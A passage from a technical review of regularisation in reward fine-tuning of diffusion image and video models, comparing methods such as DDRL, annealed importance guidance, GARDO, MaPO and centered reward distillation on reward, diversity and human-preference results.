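DDRL led in all 24 cases, though many margins are small. If the votes were spread evenly, each figure is based on about 400 comparisons and has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Chance could explain many of the individual results, but it is unlikely to explain a lead in all 24. About half of the voters had co-written the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each video, but they may have recognised the exaggerated colours typical of DanceGRPO.

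DDRL also raised the reward in every setting. With the 2B model and VideoAlign, the reward for videos generated from text rose from 0.408 to 0.604. DanceGRPO reached 0.715, but its score for agreement with the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL's rose to 1.76. Flow-GRPO stayed at 0.408, so its penalty kept the reward from rising, and its videos were still less popular than DDRL's.

In seven of the eight settings in the table, DDRL's lead over DanceGRPO was smaller than its lead over the original model, which suggests that people liked DanceGRPO's videos at least as much as the original model's. This weakens Ye and colleagues' conclusion that only DDRL raised rewards in a way that people liked. These models had trained for only 128 iterations, because Ye and colleagues stopped early to limit the damage to the competing methods. The clear preference for the original model came after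 256 iterations.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of off-policy regularisation. DDRL continued to train on high-quality videos that resembled the test set, while the competing methods used only the prompts. The methods also differed in the number of denoising steps and in their use of guidance. Adding the same videos to Flow-GRPO's training would have shown how much of the benefit came from the data.

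### Text rendering on SD3.5-M

The only image experiment used SD3.5-M and the OCR reward at 512 by 512 pixels. SD3.5-M itself generated the anchoring images, with guidance, before training. The text in these images was often wrong, but the backgrounds were detailed. Ye and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar OCR rewards.

| Model | OCR reward | PickScore | ImageReward | Net preference for DDRL |
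|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.566 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.80 | 53.0 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.855 | 1.03 | 22.1 points |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.865 | 1.14 | – |

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO tended to simplify the pictures and put large captions in the centre. DDRL kept more of the original style and realism, and its PickScore and ImageReward were almost the same as the original model's. Voters preferred DDRL by much larger margins than in most of the video comparisons. Because the anchoring images came from the original model, a better dataset can't explain the result, though generating them with guidance may have helped.

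DDRL's OCR reward was 0.022 lower than Flow-GRPO's. Part of DDRL's advantage could therefore come from less optimisation, since images tend to get worse late in training on this reward. Preference scores cannot measure diversity, though Ye and colleagues interpret DDRL's high scores as a sign that it preserved diversity.

However, on-policy regularisation doesn't always harm image quality on this task. Passaro and colleagues tuned a penalty on the model's own samples and reached a high OCR reward without a loss of measured quality. They used a different training algorithm, so their results aren't directly comparable with DDRL's.

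### An independent test on another image model

Zheng and colleagues compared DDRL on Z-Image against two KL penalties, a default one and a strong one with 100 times the coefficient. They used four rewards. The fourth combined PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. In the table, DPG-Bench tests how well images follow detailed prompts, while MUSIQ and DeQA-Score estimate image quality. Higher scores are better on all of them.

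| Training reward | Method | Reward | DPG-Bench | MUSIQ | DeQA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Default KL | 0.938 | 79.8 | 67.6 | 3.24 |
| | Strong KL | 0.952 | 83.3 | 64.7 | 3.17 |
| | DDRL | 0.923 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 3.64 |
| PickScore | Default KL | 0.842 | 82.8 | 65.7 | 3.71 |
| | Strong KL | 0.830 | 82.2 | 66.1 | 3.47 |
| | DDRL | 0.814 | 82.8 | 70.0 | 3.77 |
| HPSv2.1 | Default KL | 0.377 | 80.4 | 73.6 | 4.05 |
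| | Strong KL | 0.350 | 82.8 | 68.5 | 3.38 |
| | DDRL | 0.330 | 83.5 | 67.8 | 3.41 |
| Combined | Default KL | 1.456 | 85.8 | 72.1 | 3.87 |
| | Strong KL | 1.407 | 85.7 | 68.7 | 3.51 |
| | DDRL | 1.384 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 3.74 |

The results support Ye and colleagues' view that a stronger KL penalty does not reliably fix the problem. Raising its coefficient lowered DeQA-Score for all four rewards and MUSIQ for three of them.

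DDRL scored higher than the default penalty on these image-quality measures when training on GenEval or PickScore, but lower with the other two rewards. It also had the lowest reward of the three methods every time, so at equal rewards its gains might have been smaller and its losses larger. Zheng and colleagues' own method had higher quality scores than DDRL throughout, but they had less reason to tune DDRL carefully than their own method.

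The anchoring images in this test came from a different model, Qwen-Image-2, so DDRL was pulling Z-Image towards that model's output. This shift may have improved some qualities and worsened others. It would also count as drift under any measure that compares the result with the original Z-Image.

The choice of data therefore matters in DDRL, because flaws and gaps in the dataset affect the fine-tuned model much as flaws in the reference model do under the usual penalty. If every anchoring image for "Four roses" showed whiskey, the data would make it harder for the model to learn to generate the flowers.

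### Diffusion loss as a warning sign

Ye and colleagues also suggest a way to detect over-optimisation without human voters. In their experience, if fine-tuning raises a model's diffusion loss by more than 10%, most of its outputs show signs of reward hacking. They mention a steep rise in reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation as other possible signals, but say they have not yet found a reliable automatic test.

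The diffusion loss takes little compute to measure. Developers measure it on images that reward training cannot change, so it can reveal damage even when the on-policy KL stays flat. The 10% threshold is a rule of thumb from one group's experiments, and the group doesn't report how often it gives false alarms or misses a bad model. Even a perfect network has some diffusion loss, because no network can infer the added noise exactly from a noisy image. How much a 10% rise matters therefore depends on how much of the original loss was avoidable, which can differ between models and noise levels.

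The signal is probably less useful for DDRL, because DDRL trains the network to keep this loss low. The loss could therefore stay low even if the model learned to generate artefacts absent from the dataset.

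## Should every denoising step be held equally close to the reference?

If the aim is to keep images varied, the early denoising steps should probably be held closer to the reference than the later ones. The early steps have the most influence on what kind of image appears, so changing them can reduce diversity more than changing later steps. Experiments on small models support a stronger penalty on the early steps, but no published test on a text-to-image model seems to have shifted the penalty between steps while keeping everything else the same. Some rewards also require changes in the early steps, and some faults arise in the late ones.

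### When the kind of image is settled

Jena and colleagues object that the usual penalty applies equally to every denoising step. They argue that early steps determine which kind of image the model produces from those that fit the prompt, while late steps add fine detail. If so, penalising late steps would limit the reward the model could gain from better detail while preserving little diversity.

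Their evidence is an artificial example in which each "image" is a single number, with half of the data near −1 and half near 1. They added noise over 1,000 steps, then picked one noisy point and denoised it many times. For the denoising they used the exact score, the gradient of the log-probability, which a perfect network would supply. The results covered both clusters when the starting point was very noisy, but all ended in the same cluster when it was only slightly noisy.

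For example, suppose each cluster has a variance of 0.05 and we add noise along the straight line that flow models use. At $t=0.9$, the cluster centres have moved to −0.1 and 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9. A noisy point at the right-hand centre then has only a 51% chance of having come from the right-hand cluster. That chance rises to 87% at $t=0.5$ and almost 100% at $t=0.1$.

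Tests on image models support the same conclusion. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning*, fine-tuned a model of faces with DDPO, then sampled with it and switched back to the original model partway through. Most of the difference in the finished images came from the early steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, generated several images that shared only the first part of their trajectory. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity, and the later steps for the rest.

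The early steps matter even in deterministic sampling, because the network's predictions there decide which starting noise leads to which kind of image.

### LoRA scaling treats all steps alike

LoRA scaling, the method of shrinking the learned weight change after training, does not distinguish between steps either. If α is the fraction of the change that remains, the scaled network's prediction is approximately

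$$f_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,(f_\theta-f_{\text{ref}}),$$

as long as the change in the weights is small. The same α applies from the first step to the last.

Jena and colleagues interpret this scaling as a curvature-weighted penalty, using a lemma that assumes the training loss is convex near the fine-tuned weights and has its minimum there. A training run that stops after a fixed four hours may not have reached a minimum, so the lemma is a useful interpretation rather than an exact description. The penalty must be weighted by curvature to shrink the change in every direction by the same factor, as LoRA scaling does. An ordinary squared penalty would multiply the change in a direction with curvature $h$ by $h/(h+\kappa)$, so it would shrink flat directions more than steep ones.

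### Annealed importance guidance

Annealed importance guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues propose, changes the balance between the two models during sampling. Both networks make a prediction at the same noisy image, and the sampler uses the weighted average

$$\gamma(t)\,s_{\text{ref}}(x_t)+(1-\gamma(t))\,s_\theta(x_t),$$

where $s$ is the score that each network estimates. The weight γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, following the schedule

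$$\gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p .$$

A larger $p$ keeps the reference model in control for longer. The table gives its share of the average.

| Stage of sampling | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter of the way | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Halfway | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Three quarters of the way | 25% | 44% | 76% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a run of 25 evenly spaced steps with $p=2$, the first step uses only the reference model's prediction. Halfway through, the reference model still supplies three quarters of the average, and by then the pose and background have largely taken shape. The fine-tuned model gains the larger share only at the 19th step, and it then pulls the picture towards colours and a finish that earn a higher reward. In the sample images for a prompt about an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, SDXL fine-tuned on PickScore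 without a penalty had lost its variety of poses and backgrounds, while AIG kept much of it.

AIG requires no further training, so a developer can try several values of $p$ on one fine-tuned model. Generation takes more compute, because every step needs predictions from two networks instead of one.

### Does AIG sample from the distribution it names?

Jena and colleagues derive the weighted average from a series of distributions, one for each noise level:

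$$p_{\text{AIG}}(x_t)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)^{\gamma(t)}\,p_\theta(x_t)^{1-\gamma(t)} .$$

At the end of sampling γ is 0, so the last distribution in the series is the fine-tuned model's own. If AIG sampled exactly from that distribution, it would recover none of the lost diversity.

AIG works because the sampler does not follow this series. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) notes that, except in special cases, sampling with a weighted average of two scores does not produce the intended distributions, including the final one. This happens because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first and then multiplying, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) explains.

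Suppose the reference model makes photographs and drawings equally often, and the fine-tuned model makes 99% photographs. If sampling uses the reference model until each image is settled as a photograph or a drawing, half of the noisy images will be on their way to becoming drawings. The fine-tuned model may then refine those drawings without turning them into photographs. The output would stay close to an even split, although the last distribution in the series contains only 1% drawings.

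*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) proposes correcting inexact mixing by adding random moves at each noise level until the samples match the intended distribution. Applied fully to AIG, this correction would restore the fine-tuned model's narrow output. The formula for $p_{\text{AIG}}$ therefore does not explain AIG's benefit, and the case for the method depends on the roles of early and late steps and on experiments.

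### Mixing as a change of coefficient

Other methods keep the mixing weight constant. Let $w$ be the fine-tuned model's share, and suppose that this model has reached the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Then

$$p_{\text{ref}}^{1-w}\,p_\theta^{\,w}\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{wr/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/w$. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) uses this result to weaken or strengthen the penalty after training, and reports a close match with the predicted distributions for a model trained at β = 0.3. A share above 1 goes beyond the fine-tuned model towards still higher rewards. *DeRaDiff* (2026) also blends the two models to explore different coefficients without retraining. The problem with adding noise and multiplying applies here too, so the match with a retrained model is only approximate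 in general.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the approximation by changing the objective. They give every denoising step its own KL penalty and its own reward, which is how much that step improves the expected final reward if the reference model completes the image. Mixing the Gaussians of separately trained models at each step is exactly optimal for this objective, but this is not the objective for finished images.

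Their result also helps to interpret AIG. If the fine-tuned model were optimal for the step-by-step objective with coefficient β, giving it a share of $1-\gamma(t)$ would be equivalent to using the coefficient

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(t)} .$$

With $p=2$, this coefficient is infinite at the start, 4β halfway through and β at the end. AIG then acts like a KL penalty that is very strong in the early steps and weaker later. Jena and colleagues applied AIG to models trained without a penalty, so the equivalence is only a guide to how AIG behaves.

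### Spectral distance

FID and similar measures penalise any difference from the reference model. If fine-tuning gives every image warmer colours but keeps all the poses and settings, FID rises even though the images are as varied as before. Jena and colleagues therefore introduce a spectral distance that compares only how widely the two models' images spread.

It uses the eigenvalues of each set's feature covariance, which are the variances along its main directions. The distance is

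$$\sum_i\big(\lambda_i^{\text{ref}}-\lambda_i^{\theta}\big)^2,$$

with the eigenvalues of each set in order of size. A second version compares their logarithms. Neither version changes if all the features shift or rotate together.

In a simple example, two features have variances 4 and 1 under the reference model. One fine-tuned model keeps both variances but shifts the average by 3, so its Fréchet distance from the reference is 9 and its spectral distance is 0. A second model keeps the average but cuts the variances to 1 and 0.25, which gives a Fréchet distance of only 1.25 but a spectral distance of about 9.6. The second model is closer to the reference by Fréchet distance, even though it has lost variety.

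The spectral distance can also miss changes. If a model lost variety in pose and gained an equal amount in colour, the distance would be zero. It should therefore be used alongside other measures.

### The comparison on SD1.4 and SDXL

Jena and colleagues compared AIG with LoRA scaling and the KL penalty by measuring rewards on two large sets of test prompts. They measured diversity on a separate set of 40 complex prompts, with 50 images per prompt.

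For the models trained on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity on both architectures. LoRA scaling came close on FID but did worse on spectral distance and on recall, which measures how much of the reference model's variety the new images cover. The differences were largest on SDXL. AIG's lead was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2.

The comparison with the KL penalty is only weak evidence against a uniform penalty. The KL penalty's gradient came only from the last denoising step, where a penalty does least for diversity according to Jena and colleagues' own argument. A fair test would have applied the KL penalty to the early steps as well.

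LoRA scaling is a better comparison because it roughly corresponds to a constant mixing weight. AIG's lead over it therefore suggests that the schedule itself helps. A direct test would mix the two models' predictions with a constant γ and compare the results with AIG's at the same reward.

AIG also had higher CLIP scores than LoRA scaling on most sets of prompts, but not on the set for photographs. Reward training had made the images more like cartoons, and AIG kept more of that style because the fine-tuned model controls the last denoising steps.

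In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. For each vote, they compared nine images from AIG with nine from another model for the same prompt, judging diversity, quality and agreement with the prompt. They clearly preferred AIG for diversity and quality, and found no loss of agreement with the prompt. The preference held for both architectures and both rewards, and when each participant had equal weight.

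The study compared AIG only with models fine-tuned without regularisation. The votes therefore show that AIG repairs much of the damage from unrestricted training, but they provide no evidence that people prefer it to a well-tuned KL penalty or to LoRA scaling.

The same average could be applied to a flow model's velocities, because the velocity at a given noisy image depends linearly on the score. There seems to be no published test of AIG on a flow model.

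### Protecting early steps during training

Leaving the early steps out of training does not prevent them from changing. Beyler and Bach (2026) point out in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that all the steps share one network, so training the late steps can also change the early ones. In the models of Jena and colleagues, for example, poses and backgrounds lost their variety even though the reward gradients passed through only the last step.

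Barceló and colleagues tried a related approach on their model of faces. They added noise to an image up to some intermediate step and trained only on the denoising steps from there. The original model scored 5.11 for aesthetics and 10.3 on the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct images. DDPO raised the aesthetic score to 5.55 but cut the Vendi score to 4.6. With fixed starting steps, the new method kept a Vendi score of 9.9 but reached only 5.18 for aesthetics. A version that chose the starting step automatically reached 5.41 and 9.6, giving up about a third of DDPO's aesthetic gain while keeping most of the original variety, although some of that variety may simply reflect the lower reward.

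A time-dependent penalty protects the early steps explicitly. Han and colleagues had already allowed a separate KL coefficient for each step in their theory. Beyler and Bach build such a penalty into adjoint matching, the method that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derived from stochastic control. In the simplest version, the penalty is higher before a chosen switching time. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising

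$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{whole path})-\beta w_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{path before the switch}),$$

where $w_0$ sets the extra cost of early changes. The ordinary path KL remains in the objective, so this method adds protection without removing any.

The first test used two equally common clusters of points, one more tightly packed than the other. The reward favoured points close to a line through both centres. Moving each cluster's points towards the line would increase the reward, but the KL-regularised optimum also makes the tighter cluster more common, because its points score better on average. As β approaches zero, its share rises from 50% to about 59%. Ordinary adjoint matching followed this prediction, with even more imbalance at high rewards. With a very strong penalty on at least the first half of sampling, the reward rose while the balance stayed the same.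 Applying that penalty to only the first quarter hardly helped, because the clusters had not yet separated.

The second test used handwritten digits, with average brightness as the reward. A model can raise this reward by brightening every digit or by generating more zeros, which contain more white pixels than ones. At a reward of 0.176, ordinary adjoint matching produced 18.0% zeros and 3.4% ones. The weighted method reached 0.180 with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. Because the two methods differ only in the time weight, this is the clearest evidence so far that moving the penalty towards early steps improves the trade-off, although digits are far simpler than images generated from prompts.

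### An early penalty on SD3.5-M and FLUX

Liu, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to text-to-image models. The standard step KL divides by the sampler's variance, which they argue makes it weakest in the early steps, where diversity is most at risk. They removed this division, applied the new penalty to the first four denoising steps and left the later steps unpenalised. Training used ten steps for SD3.5-M and six for FLUX.1-dev.

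With the Flow-GRPO noise schedule and equal step lengths, their new penalty reduces to the squared velocity difference with a constant time weight. Its novelty is therefore more in the steps it applies to than in its formula. Unlike the method of Beyler and Bach, it loses the guarantee that a small path KL provides, because the late steps can change the finished image without being penalised.

The full method combines the early penalty with a reward for rare kinds of image. On SD3.5-M trained with PickScore, it reached a DreamSim diversity of 0.152, against 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, with a slightly higher PickScore. On FLUX.1-dev, diversity was 0.158 against 0.138. The early penalty raised diversity even without the reward, though adding the reward brought a significant further gain. But the Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the penalty slowed its training too much. The full method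 was therefore not compared with a run that used the ordinary KL penalty and reached the same PickScore.

### When early steps have to change

Protecting the early steps assumes that every kind of image the reference model makes has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that this usually holds for changes of style but may fail for the number, attributes or position of objects. If the reference model is about to draw two clocks and the prompt asks for four, the late steps can hardly add the other two. In their tests, AIG greatly improved image quality but did not significantly improve agreement with the prompt. A strict early penalty might likewise be unhelpful when training on GenEval.

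Barceló and colleagues also found that the best steps to train differed between rewards. Training for aesthetic quality worked better from less noisy steps, while training for larger or smaller compressed files worked better from noisier ones.

Faults in texture and finish may require the opposite of AIG. *MixGRPO* (2025) uses the fine-tuned model for the first 80% of the steps and the original model for the rest, and reports that this reduces reward hacking while keeping images close to human preferences. Using the fine-tuned model for only the first 20% of the steps raised the average ImageReward from 1.09 to 1.37. The early steps can therefore contribute much of the reward, so holding them close to the reference model may reduce it.

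## Should every image be penalised, and against which reference?

A penalty on every image slows improvements as well as faults, because the reference model is usually worse than the model developers want. Training is faster if the penalty applies only to suspect images, or if it compares the model with a recent version of itself. But a reference that developers update during training limits only how far the model moves in each stage, so total drift can still grow, as it did in published measurements.

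### When the reference model is the obstacle

Reference mismatch occurs when the reference model lacks the features that the reward or the preference data favour. For example, Stable Diffusion produces pictures of whiskey for the prompt "Four roses".

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, studied this problem in Diffusion-DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images. Diffusion-DPO tries to raise the probability of the preferred image $x^w$ by a larger factor than that of the rejected image $x^l$. This is equivalent to

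$$\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_\theta(x^l)}>\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)} .$$

Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to make the rejected image as the preferred one. A fine-tuned model that lowers this ratio to 100 meets the condition, but still almost always makes the wrong image. Training continues past this point because widening the gap between the two sides still lowers the loss, but by less and less.

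Hong and colleagues expect Diffusion-DPO to add little in the reverse case, where the reference model already strongly favours the preferred images.

Their method, margin-aware preference optimization (MaPO), removes the reference model from the loss. It adds the ordinary diffusion loss on the preferred image to a weighted margin term,

$$-\ln\sigma\big(T\,[\phi(x^w)-\phi(x^l)]\big),\qquad \phi(x)=\frac{\ell(x)}{e^{\ell(x)}-1},$$

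where $\ell(x)$ is the network's denoising error on an image, σ is the logistic function and $T$ is the number of noise levels. The score φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. With $T=1000$ and errors of 0.10 on the preferred image and 0.11 on the rejected one, the margin term is already below 0.01. Training therefore stops pushing the rejected image away once it is slightly harder to denoise than the preferred one.

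To create a mismatch, Hong and colleagues used SDXL to generate 1,000 pairs of images for each of two styles, cartoon and pixel art. In each pair, the preferred image had the chosen style and the rejected one was realistic. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' images for 100 new prompts and chose MaPO's over Diffusion-DPO's in almost every case for pixel art and in at least 73% of cases for cartoons. Even with β lowered from 2,500 to as little as 50, Diffusion-DPO produced hardly any cartoon style.

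The reference model may not be the main reason for this gap. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images also uses no reference model, and MaPO beat it by at least 73% too. Part of MaPO's advantage must therefore come from contrasting good and bad images. SDXL could also make both styles when asked, since it had generated the training images, but it didn't tend to use them without being asked.

MaPO's flexibility also has a drawback. When a prompt asked for "cinematic composition", the model trained on cartoons still drew a cartoon. Hong and colleagues count this as a success, but a developer who wants users to control the style would count it as harmful drift, and no term in the loss penalises it.

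On a million ordinary preference pairs, where the mismatch was mild, automatic scores showed little benefit from dropping the reference model. MaPO scored 31.2 on HPSv2.1 against 31.1 for Diffusion-DPO, and 22.5 on PickScore against 22.7. But visitors to a public comparison site preferred MaPO, which ranked 7th of 25 models, while Diffusion-DPO ranked 20th.

### Penalising only suspect images

*GARDO* keeps the KL penalty but applies it to few images. A counting task in the paper shows the drawback of a uniform penalty. SD3.5-M was trained for 2,000 steps on prompts that asked for one to nine objects. Accuracy reached 77% without a penalty, 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which the original model got right 1% of the time, accuracy was 28%, 27% and 9% respectively. The strong penalty clearly held back a real improvement, though longer training might have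 narrowed the gap.

GARDO looks for images that score much better on the proxy reward than on two other scores, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image's win rate $w$ on a score is the number of other images in the batch that it beats, divided by the batch size. The uncertainty score is

$$U(x)=w_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\tfrac12\big[w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big].$$

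Suppose a batch contains five pictures for the "diamond sale" prompt:

| Image | OCR reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | OCR win rate | Average of the other two win rates | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain banner | 1.00 | 4.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | **0.8** |
| Jeweller's window | 0.91 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Street at dusk | 0.82 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Market stall | 0.64 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
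| Crowded display | 0.45 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The banner has the best OCR reward and the worst scores on everything else, so it gets the penalty. The jeweller's window has one wrong letter but is good on all three scores, so training can make it more likely without a penalty. GARDO starts by penalising the 10% of images with the highest $U$, which is two or three of the 24 images it generates per prompt.

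The score depends on ranks within a batch, which causes two problems. If every image had turned into a banner, the ranks would reflect only small differences between banners, and GARDO would leave most of them unpenalised. GARDO also adjusts the share of images it penalises according to the average $U$ in the batch, but under the published formula that average is zero unless some images tie, because every win for one image is a loss for another. The adjustment therefore responds to ties, which are common with the OCR reward, rather than to the number of faulty images. In the reported run, the share stayed at around 10%.

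GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the measured KL exceeds 0.0001, and at least once every 100 steps. The reason is that a fixed reference model keeps good but unusual images rare, since equally rewarded images have the same relative probabilities at the optimum as they do under the reference model.

Finally, GARDO favours images that are both good and unusual. It measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour among the images for the same prompt, using features from the vision network DINOv3. If an image's advantage (its reward relative to the group) is positive, GARDO multiplies it by this distance, so a strange but poor image gains nothing. GARDO describes this as amplifying the reward, but the average distance between two of the original model's images is only about 0.22, so the published formula shrinks positive advantages, and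 shrinks them least for unusual images. This reweighting is a rule of thumb rather than the gradient of an objective for the whole distribution of images.

### How well GARDO works

The developers first tried GARDO on a small diffusion model of points in several clusters. With a large β, DDPO failed to raise the reward, and with a small β, it collapsed. The diversity rule alone found all the high-reward clusters, including one with a tenth of the density of the others in the original model. The complete method also found them all and reached the maximum reward.

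The next table shows results on SD3.5-M. HPSv3 is a newer preference score, and diversity is the average distance between DINOv3 features, multiplied by 100. The uniform penalty used β = 0.01 and GARDO used β = 0.04.

| Training reward | Method | Steps | Reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | – | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| OCR | No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
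| | Uniform penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| | GARDO without diversity rule | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| | GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.0 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| | Uniform penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| | GARDO without diversity rule | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
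| | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO trained almost as fast as the run without a penalty and did far less damage. The GARDO paper describes its other measures as unseen, but not all are independent of training. GARDO uses ImageReward and the aesthetic score to choose which images to penalise, and DINOv3 features in its diversity rule. PickScore and HPSv3 are better tests, and on GenEval both ended slightly below the original model's values.

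At the same number of steps, the uniform penalty had a lower reward but equal or better PickScore and HPSv3. These runs therefore show that GARDO is faster, but they don't show that it gives better images at an equal reward. A test with DiffusionNFT, one of the fast methods that train on finished images, is more convincing. After 1,200 steps with a uniform penalty, the GenEval reward was 0.90 and HPSv3 was 10.04. GARDO reached 0.95 and 12.17 in 400 steps. Diversity was still only 14.6, about two thirds of the original model's.

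In the ablations, diversity fell below the original model's on both tasks when the diversity rule was removed. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny differences when all the rewards in a group are similar. Removing this division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and diversity from 18.2 to 19.4 on the OCR task with no penalty.

No ablation separates the effect of penalising only suspect images from that of replacing the reference model, so either could explain the gain in speed. Penalising 10% of images with β = 0.04 also gives an average coefficient of only 0.004. To show that choosing suspect images helps, the developers would have needed a comparison run that penalised a random 10% of images, or every image at β = 0.004.

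### Anchoring to the guided reference model

A reference model can also be weak because training uses it without classifier-free guidance. Guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the predicted velocity:

$$v_{\text{guided}}=v_{\text{no prompt}}+\gamma\,(v_{\text{prompt}}-v_{\text{no prompt}}).$$

People normally use SD3.5-M with a guidance scale of γ = 4.5, but many fast training methods set γ = 1, which turns guidance off and halves the number of predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) reports that the original model's average reward on GenEval training prompts is 0.410 with guidance and 0.164 without it. A penalty relative to the unguided model pulls the fine-tuned model towards images that users would not normally see.

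*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises the difference from the guided reference model. At the KL-regularised optimum, each image's reward equals $\beta\ln(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Centered reward distillation (CRD), the paper's method, removes this constant by subtracting each side's average over a group of images for the same prompt. It then trains the model to make the centred log-ratios match the centred rewards. PRDP, by Deng and colleagues, compared two images at a time, and CRD extends this comparison to whole groups. CRD estimates each log-ratio from how much better the current network denoises the image than the reference network does.

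The reference model in this part of CRD is a moving average of earlier versions of the model. A separate penalty compares the model with the frozen original:

$$\beta_{\text{init}}\;r(x)\,\|v_\theta(x_t)-v_{\text{guided}}(x_t)\|^2,$$

with $r(x)$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image with a reward of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with a reward of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues want poor images to change freely, and want to stop high-scoring ones from drifting into flaws in the reward. Unlike GARDO, this rule needs no other scores, but it can't tell a genuine success from an exploit. If the model correctly drew flowers for "Four roses" and earned a high reward, the penalty would be stronger than for a whiskey bottle.

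In the next table, AWM and DiffusionNFT are fast methods like CRD. All scores except the reward come from DrawBench prompts. AWM used guidance in training and when generating the test images, while CRD and DiffusionNFT generated theirs without it.

| Training reward | Method | Reward | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | – | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
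| | AWM with guidance | 0.86 | 1.06 | 22.12 | 0.278 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| | CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| OCR | Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| | AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 | 0.283 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| | CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

CRD avoided the damage that DiffusionNFT did, especially on text, although DiffusionNFT also reached a higher OCR reward. CRD did not clearly beat Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, whose images scored slightly higher on all three measures at the same OCR reward. CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed.

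Guidance itself seems to explain much of the improvement. Adding it to AWM raised ImageReward from −0.64 to 0.96, while the OCR reward barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. However, Zhu and colleagues found the guided images over-saturated.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, explain why the guided reference model helps. If $\mu_\gamma$ is the reference model's image distribution with guidance and $\mu_1$ is the distribution without it, then for any model $q$

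$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mu_\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[r+\beta\ln\frac{\mu_\gamma}{\mu_1}\Big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mu_1).$$

Using the guided model as the reference is therefore equivalent to adding a reward for images that guidance makes more likely. Those images tend to be clearer and closer to the prompt, but they are also less diverse than the unguided model's. Zhu and colleagues do not report a measure of diversity.

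If the model never generates the desired image, the reward has nothing to reinforce, so a better reference or a weaker penalty won't help. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding real data. Their model struggled to generate blue and green zebras, even though its training prompts covered the colours about evenly.

### Small stages and total drift

A frozen reference model limits total drift. The reference model has zero KL penalty, so the model that maximises the KL-regularised objective must gain at least enough expected reward over the reference to offset its own penalty, which is β times its KL divergence from the reference. If the reward is between 0 and 1, that divergence is at most 1/β.

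This argument fails if the reference moves. Zhu and colleagues show that if training reaches the optimum $K$ times, and the new model becomes the reference each time, the result is

$$p_K(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\beta}.$$

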